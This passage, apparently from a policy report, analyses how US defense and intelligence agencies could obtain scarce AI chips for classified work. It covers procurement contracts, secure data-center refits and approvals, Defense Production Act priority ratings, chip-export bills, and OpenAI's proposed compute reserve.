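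Other transaction agreements are faster because they fall outside most procurement rules, which lets the Pentagon negotiate something closer to a commercial deal. Mahmood says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made them the default way for the military to buy AI tools. They work well for testing a model or buying a few servers, but even with a faster contract, the Pentagon still needs a building with power and cooling.

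### What Nvidia agreed to in May 2026

The War Department announcement of May 1, 2026, says that eight companies will "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, but it doesn't promise any chips. Nvidia's part centers on Nemotron, its family of open AI models, according to TechSpot. Because the models are open, the Pentagon can inspect and change them. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) also lists Nvidia as a model supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft as infrastructure providers.

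The agreement could still help Nvidia sell chips. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes Palantir bringing Nemotron to isolated government systems that run on Nvidia hardware. But an agency that was short of Grace Blackwell chips in April 2026 was no closer to getting them on May 2.

Breaking Defense reported that in May some of the eight companies were already under contract, while others were still finalizing details. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup, hadn't released a model yet. The announcement therefore gave the Pentagon a list of approved suppliers rather than eight working systems. In July a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) criticized the Pentagon for telling Congress and the public so little about its use of such tools.

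### Secure buildings and cleared staff

Amazon had only one Secret region, a group of data centers for secret-level work, from 2017 until October 2025, when it announced a second (AWS, 2025). If agencies want a backup in case one region fails, a new chip has to be installed in both.

Amazon's Blackwell B200 machines use air cooling instead of liquid, according to insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025), so they could go into many existing rooms. But they don't link 72 chips together as the rack does. Amazon says it can add liquid cooling to existing data centers, so a classified site might need a refit rather than a new building.

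A refit is slower in a secure facility. Pipes and cables have to pass through walls that keep sound and electronic signals from escaping, so security officials need to approve each opening. Electricians and plumbers without clearances need escorts. A top-secret clearance took around eight months on average in 2024, so a company can't quickly hire more people to run the machines. Clearances make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place someone in the facility, though they don't stop every leak, and Edward Snowden had a clearance.

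Mahmood suggests that the government could build or convert secure data centers, with at least 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, in as little as 18 months. He bases this on commercial construction, which doesn't have to meet the same security rules. That timeline seems optimistic for a first project, but more plausible for a site that already has power and accreditation.

### Permission to operate

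A finished system still needs permission to run. For a commercial cloud, assessors test the security controls and DISA grants a provisional authorization. An official at the agency that will use the service then reviews the planned use, accepts the remaining risk and signs an authority to operate. The system also needs approval to connect to a classified network. A new type of accelerator brings new firmware and drivers, so officials may have to review parts of an approved service again.

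The best-documented recent delay involves software on an unclassified platform. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini there. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). Both models went live on August 31, almost nine months after the launch, as reported in Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). DISA and the NSA took part in the security tests, a former official said in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Nobody has published how much of the nine months went to testing, and contract negotiations may have taken some of that time.

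Officials have good reason to be careful with these approvals, which Stanley called "bureaucratic roadblocks". In 2008 malicious software from an infected USB drive spread through the Pentagon's classified networks, and the cleanup took more than a year. A model that reads intelligence from many offices would also be a valuable target.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Since 2019, the Pentagon has tested flexible funding in a pilot that lets some programs pay for developing, buying and maintaining software from a single research account. Mahmood wants to extend this approach to AI tools generally, but the pilot is designed for software, so it wouldn't help pay for racks and buildings. DISA runs some of its computing services on a revolving fund, which is a partial model for hardware. Military offices pay to use the machines, and the fees help replace them. A similar fund for accelerators would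 need a large first payment from Congress and enough users to keep the machines busy.

Another option is to reuse security approvals. In mid-2026 Amazon opened a version of its Secret cloud to defense contractors, who previously had to build their own secure systems. Amazon says this cuts setup from months to days (Washington Technology, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, 2026), though getting the service approved took years. DISA is also considering accepting approvals from intelligence agencies and the civilian government. It may let new companies start setting up before their approval is complete (MeriTalk, *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*). However, a mistake in a shared approval affects everyone who relies on it. The Pentagon is also piloting AI agents that write some of the compliance paperwork (Edwards, *Cameron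 Stanley*, 2026), but no results have been published yet.

Building secure space in advance would probably save the most time. In the four-year illustration, an agency with a ready room and an existing contract would wait 25 months instead of 49, and most of that wait would be for funding. The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos is some evidence that this works. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, and the laboratory announced in August that it was running frontier models on Venado. OpenAI cites this case in its letter calling for a compute reserve.

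A room with 2.4 megawatts for computing could hold 20 Blackwell racks at 120 kilowatts each or, later, 13 Rubin racks at 180 kilowatts each. Together, the Rubin racks would do about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as the Blackwell racks. But the pipes, floors and power connections would have to handle the denser racks, so the agency should pay for some spare capacity in them at the start.

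The government could also promise to buy capacity before a company builds it. Amazon already lets customers of its unclassified government cloud reserve accelerators up to eight weeks ahead, for as long as six months (AWS, 2026). That helps an office with a short project, but eight weeks is too little notice for Amazon to prepare a classified site. A four-year reservation of 2,000 accelerators at $3.50 an hour each would be worth about $245 million, which might justify the work.

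Agencies usually can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so they would need special permission for a commitment that long. Lawmakers allow this for some weapons. The Senate's 2027 defense spending bill includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, MeriTalk reported. Accelerators would need different terms because they become outdated quickly, while a missile delivered in the fourth year can be the same as one delivered in the first. The contract should specify an amount of computing power and require the supplier to update the chips. Otherwise, the agency could still be paying for Blackwell chips in 2030.

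## Can the government get scarce chips ahead of other buyers?

US agencies can legally put their orders ahead of commercial ones at Nvidia and other suppliers in the United States, but they can't require the same of TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea. That limit probably wouldn't matter for an order of 10,000 accelerators, which Nvidia could fill from about 15 hours of its normal output. Priority doesn't help an agency that lacks money or a suitable building, though, and those shortages have caused most of the delay so far.

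### How a rated order works

Title I of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have delegated this power to several departments, and the Commerce Department has it for most manufactured goods, including chips. Commerce lets the Pentagon, the Energy Department and a few other agencies put a priority rating on their own orders. The NSA can do this because it is part of the Pentagon, but the CIA would probably have to go through the Pentagon or Commerce.

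| | Unrated order | DO rating | DX rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any buyer | The Pentagon and other authorized agencies | Programs that the defense secretary or deputy secretary approves |
| What it goes ahead of | Nothing | Unrated orders | DO and unrated orders |
| Time the supplier has to answer | No set time | 15 working days | 10 working days |

The Pentagon keeps its list of DX programs short. It has included nuclear missiles and missile defense.

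A supplier that normally sells the item has to accept a rated order. It can refuse if the agency won't pay the supplier's usual price or agree to its usual terms, but it can't charge the agency more than other customers. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It delays unrated orders only as much as it needs to, and it puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, which passes the priority down the supply chain. A company that willfully breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to Nvidia.

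Under the Act, if Nvidia delivers late to a cloud company because it was filling a rated order, the cloud company can't collect damages. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the Act gives suppliers this immunity but doesn't promise that the government will cover their losses. Because the Act is American law, a foreign customer suing in a foreign court might still win.

A rated order moves one purchase up the line, while an allocation order lets the government decide how companies divide a whole supply, for example by making every accelerator seller set aside 10% for defense. To control the general civilian market this way, the president must first find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. The government has rarely used allocation since the early Cold War, though the Federal Emergency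 Management Agency used it in 2020 to keep masks from leaving the country.

### Have agencies used it for AI chips?

Agencies may well have put ratings on orders for AI chips, but there is no public record of a rated order that made Nvidia delay a commercial customer. The Pentagon puts a DO rating on most of what it buys, so some of its AI chip orders probably had one. If so, the ratings didn't prevent the shortage of May 2026.

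AI chips don't seem to have a DX rating. *The Soldier's Servant*, Cowan's critical essay on data centers, recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended the rating in 2024 as part of a "Manhattan Project-like" AI program.

Presidents have used the Act for many other things. The Biden administration used priority ratings during the 2022 infant formula shortage, and in 2023 it used a different part of the Act to make AI companies report on their largest training runs. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it to let weapons makers work out supply problems together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion under the Act, and the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions.

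### Is the power in force?

The Defense Production Act's priority power was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. Congress had moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30 in its previous defense bill (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and the stopgap spending law then moved it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). On December 5, Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, said Congress would probably extend the stopgap into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*). A law extending the stopgap would probably extend the Act too.

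A lapse in the Act would do limited damage. When it lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies couldn't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but existing rated orders stayed valid, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's guide *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Agencies could arguably also place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating. The protection from lawsuits never expires. An agency that expects to need chips in early 2027 would still be safer signing a rated contract before December 11.

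The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years. The bill would allow priority ratings only in response to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit might change little, because dozens of national emergencies are usually in effect and a president could cite one. But if courts read it strictly, the Pentagon could lose routine use of ratings in peacetime, when it has to buy the machines it would need in a war. The Senate had no matching bill in August, and the House bill expires on January 3, 2027, if Congress hasn't passed it.

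### Following an order for 10,000 accelerators

Suppose the NSA has the money and the rooms for 139 Grace Blackwell racks, and on December 7 it orders them with a DO rating for delivery by the end of March. A server maker such as Dell would probably take the order and pass the rating on to Nvidia.

Nvidia has until about the end of December to respond to the order. It can't refuse on the grounds that it has promised its output to Microsoft and OpenAI, because their orders are unrated. It makes about 5.9 million accelerators a year, or 16,000 a day. If it spread the delay evenly, each commercial customer would wait about 15 hours longer. If it took all 10,000 accelerators from one customer expecting 100,000, that customer would be 10% short until Nvidia caught up.

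The order needs about 20,000 processor dies, or 500 wafers at 40 good dies each, and 80,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has to put the DO rating on any parts it orders from American suppliers, which include TSMC's Arizona plant because it makes Blackwell wafers in the United States. But the rating is no longer binding once those wafers leave for packaging in Taiwan, because Commerce's rules apply only to transactions in the United States. TSMC's Taiwanese plants can treat a DO-rated order like any other.

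In 2026 TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and it keeps some for Apple even when others would pay more, according to CNAS. American officials could press Taiwan's government for help, but they couldn't take TSMC to court over a refusal.

In 2023 the Pentagon signed an arrangement with South Korea under which the two governments help each other's defense orders get priority. Korean companies can promise to make a reasonable effort to prioritize US defense orders, but nothing obliges them to. The Pentagon has not publicly announced a similar arrangement with Taiwan. The Act's subsidies can go to companies in certain allied countries, as Levin (2025) told a House committee, but that list doesn't include Taiwan or South Korea.

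The NSA would probably still get its racks on time. The order is small enough that Nvidia can fill it without extra wafers or memory, by giving the NSA some of the accelerators it was already making with TSMC and SK Hynix. The DO rating binds Nvidia wherever its chips are made.

Getting chips ahead of other buyers is harder for larger orders. The 300,000 or so accelerators that the Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan might buy would take 19 days of Nvidia's output, and other customers would notice. In a blockade of Taiwan, a priority rating would only help the government get accelerators already in the United States. Officials could then rate orders for cloud capacity, or use allocation to make cloud companies set some aside, but nobody has tried either on a large scale for AI.

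Ratings might speed up the buildings more than the chips. Cowan says that delivery of a transformer for a new substation takes more than 160 weeks. A DO rating could bring delivery of an American-made transformer forward by months or years, while a rating on the racks saves little time if the room has no power. Energy projects also need this equipment. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), a September order, sends energy disputes between departments first to the National Energy Dominance Council. The National Security Council also takes part if a dispute affects military operations.

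### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have let American buyers claim advanced AI chips ahead of Chinese ones without a government purchase order. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored it in 2025. To get an export license for the chips, a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first, according to Mondaq. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and didn't expect the export to create one.

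The first version also covered sales to allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The version the Senate passed in October 2025 covered sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China.

Supporters thought American companies shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese ones. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, an advocacy group's announcement, MacKenzie pointed out that Nvidia was developing a chip for China more powerful than the H100. Opponents included Nvidia and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that the bill would damage the world market for American chips. That concern has some basis, because a foreign company can't plan a data center around chips that any American buyer may claim first. CSIS's *The GAIN AI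 Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* objected that the bill would also restrict older chips Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits.

The two sides also disagreed about whether there was a shortage. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Jensen Huang said on a 2025 earnings call that "everything is sold out", and Nvidia later explained that he meant cloud rentals, not chip sales. By 2026 the shortage was clear, which makes the bill look more reasonable than it did when Congress rejected it.

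Congress dropped the measure from the final defense bill in December 2025 after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. A month later Commerce put similar conditions into its rule on selling the H200 to China, including that American customers can get enough of the chip. Banks's office says the rule contains the "core principles" of his bill. But Commerce can change the rule without asking Congress, and the rule relies mostly on sellers' certifications.

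The main successor is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 in January 2026. The House version would ban selling China any chip more powerful than the H200. For the H200 and similar chips, Congress would get 30 days' notice of each license and could vote to block it. Khawam notes that Congress has had the same power over arms sales for 50 years. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales, and none has succeeded, mostly because the president can veto them.

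Senator Jim Banks got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's 2027 defense bill in July, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months. Commerce would have to certify that exports of weaker chips won't undermine American supply or take up foundry capacity. Representative Brian Mast wrote the House bill, and conservative groups such as American Compass support it. Sacks and Huang opposed it, and much of the tech industry objected to the Senate version. The House and Senate hadn't agreed on a final defense bill by mid-November. If the bill dies, supporters may do better next year, since Warren will probably chair the Senate committee that handles both export controls and the Defense Production Act.

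Some evidence suggests that limiting exports frees up supply. According to CNAS, when H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity to its Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. But neither bill would give an intelligence agency priority over OpenAI. An agency that wants chips ahead of American companies needs to use a rated order or buy early.

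### OpenAI's idea of a reserve

OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to the four leaders of Congress on May 26, 2026, four days after the New York Times reported the spy agencies' shortage. Lehane (2026) asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff, ready before an emergency. He said it should be secure, under government control and "refreshable". He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stockpile, but acknowledged differences. The letter doesn't specify a size, a cost or an agency to run it.

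OpenAI would benefit from this proposal. Its newest models needed chips that the agencies lacked, so the government would be paying to remove an obstacle to buying those models. The argument could still be right, but a company whose models run on older chips might have proposed something cheaper.

The comparison with oil is weak because chips become outdated. A barrel of oil the government bought in 1985 is still useful. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, $490 million of racks would do the work of $245 million of new ones after two years and about $120 million after four. By then, the old racks may also be unable to run the newest models.

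Leaving chips idle is also much more wasteful than storing oil. At $3.50 an hour each, 10,000 accelerators could earn about $307 million a year in rent, so if they were switched off for two years, the lost rent would exceed their purchase price. During a shortage, it would also keep them from others who could use them.

Oil also gets used up, so a country that loses its oil imports needs more within weeks. Accelerators keep working after chip imports stop, and American companies own most of the world's accelerators. A blockade of Taiwan would slow the growth of US computing power but leave nearly all existing capacity running. The government would lack access to that capacity for secret work, but stockpiling spare racks is only one way to get that access.

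A reserve makes more sense if the machines work every day on tasks that can stop in a crisis, such as processing the backlog of old intercepts. Such a reserve is close to owning enough computers, which requires funding every year. "Refreshable" may be the most important word in the letter, since the Pentagon's plan for AI computers has almost no visible funding for replacements. Stockpiling spare parts and power equipment would also make sense, because they age more slowly than chips.

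### Paying for a place in line

The government has cheaper ways to prepare for a crisis than an idle reserve. For 139 racks at $3.5 million each, with a guessed option fee of 10% a year, they compare like this:

| | Paid before a crisis | Available in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Idle reserve | $490 million, plus rooms | The racks, which may be out of date |
| Advance purchase | $490 million, mostly on delivery | Racks already running other government work |
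| Option | $49 million a year, plus rooms | New racks at a price set beforehand |
| Standby scheme | Ordinary cloud business | Companies' own machines, for a few weeks or months |

An advance purchase reserves production before other buyers do. Long-term contracts tie up so much capacity that some buyers can't get more at any price. According to CNAS, TSMC has sold its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. But the stopgap law bars the Pentagon from most new projects and from starting certain multiyear purchases. On December 5, the White House budget director acknowledged that the reconciliation bill, which was supposed to pay for the Pentagon's AI computers, probably would not pass.

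An option would give the agency the right to take racks from a company later, for fees totaling $196 million over four years. If a crisis came, the agency would pay another $490 million for the racks, or $686 million in all. Buying the racks now and leaving them idle would cost $490 million whether or not a crisis came. The option is cheaper on average unless the chance of a crisis in those four years is above 60%. This comparison leaves out the advantage of getting newer chips.

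The seller will want to break an option when the agency needs it most, because chips will then be worth far more than the agreed price. A rated order would help by giving the agency a legal right to go first and protecting the seller from claims by customers whose orders it delays. The option would still set the price and which racks the agency gets. Cloud companies already sell cheaper capacity that they can take back at short notice, so they could give that to the government first and interrupt only customers who had accepted the risk.

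A standby scheme would work like the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the model for Carroll's proposal to move some classified work into commercial data centers. The military has activated the fleet only three times in more than 70 years, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. Airlines join for the peacetime business, but cloud companies have less reason to. The Pentagon's main cloud contract has brought in about $1 billion a year for four companies combined, while the biggest American tech companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave might find the business more attractive.

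The agreements that Trump authorized for weapons makers in June could be a starting point. They let competing companies plan together with the government, with some protection from antitrust law. Nvidia and the cloud companies could use one to decide in advance who would give up which machines. Testing this with unclassified work would cost little.

### Who would have to wait

When a rated order takes 10,000 accelerators, Nvidia largely decides which customers wait. It would probably rather delay a university or a startup than Microsoft, which buys more and might switch to another chip. CNAS warned in May that rising chip costs could price researchers out of AI computing. The government's main program to give them access got $30 million for fiscal 2026, which would rent fewer than 1,000 accelerators for a year at $3.50 an hour each. If the government uses ratings heavily, it should probably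 also reserve some capacity for researchers.

Frequent use of rated orders could also make companies less willing to work with the government. A company can refuse a rated order for something it doesn't sell, so a cloud company could avoid the obligation by never offering a classified service. Customers who worry about losing their place in line might prefer wafers from Taiwan to those from Arizona, where ratings apply. An agency that can always go first also has less reason to plan ahead. At the current scale of government purchases, these effects are probably small.

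Favoritism is a bigger worry. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the administration used the Act's money and authority for energy projects backed by Republicans in several contested races, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). One was a gas pipeline that received $42 million and had the support of Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a toss-up race. This doesn't prove that politics decided who got the money, which was given as subsidies rather than through priority ratings. Still, in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the Act as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under both parties.

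A DX rating could be worth more to an AI company than a subsidy. If the Pentagon gave one company a DX-rated contract to run its models for the military, the company would order the accelerators it needed with the same rating, and Nvidia would have to deliver them before chips ordered by the company's rivals. The company would be allowed to use the rating only for chips the contract required, but outsiders would have trouble checking how many that was, and rivals might never learn why their own chips were late. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring agencies to report every rated order above a certain number of accelerators to the intelligence and defense committees, which can read classified contracts.
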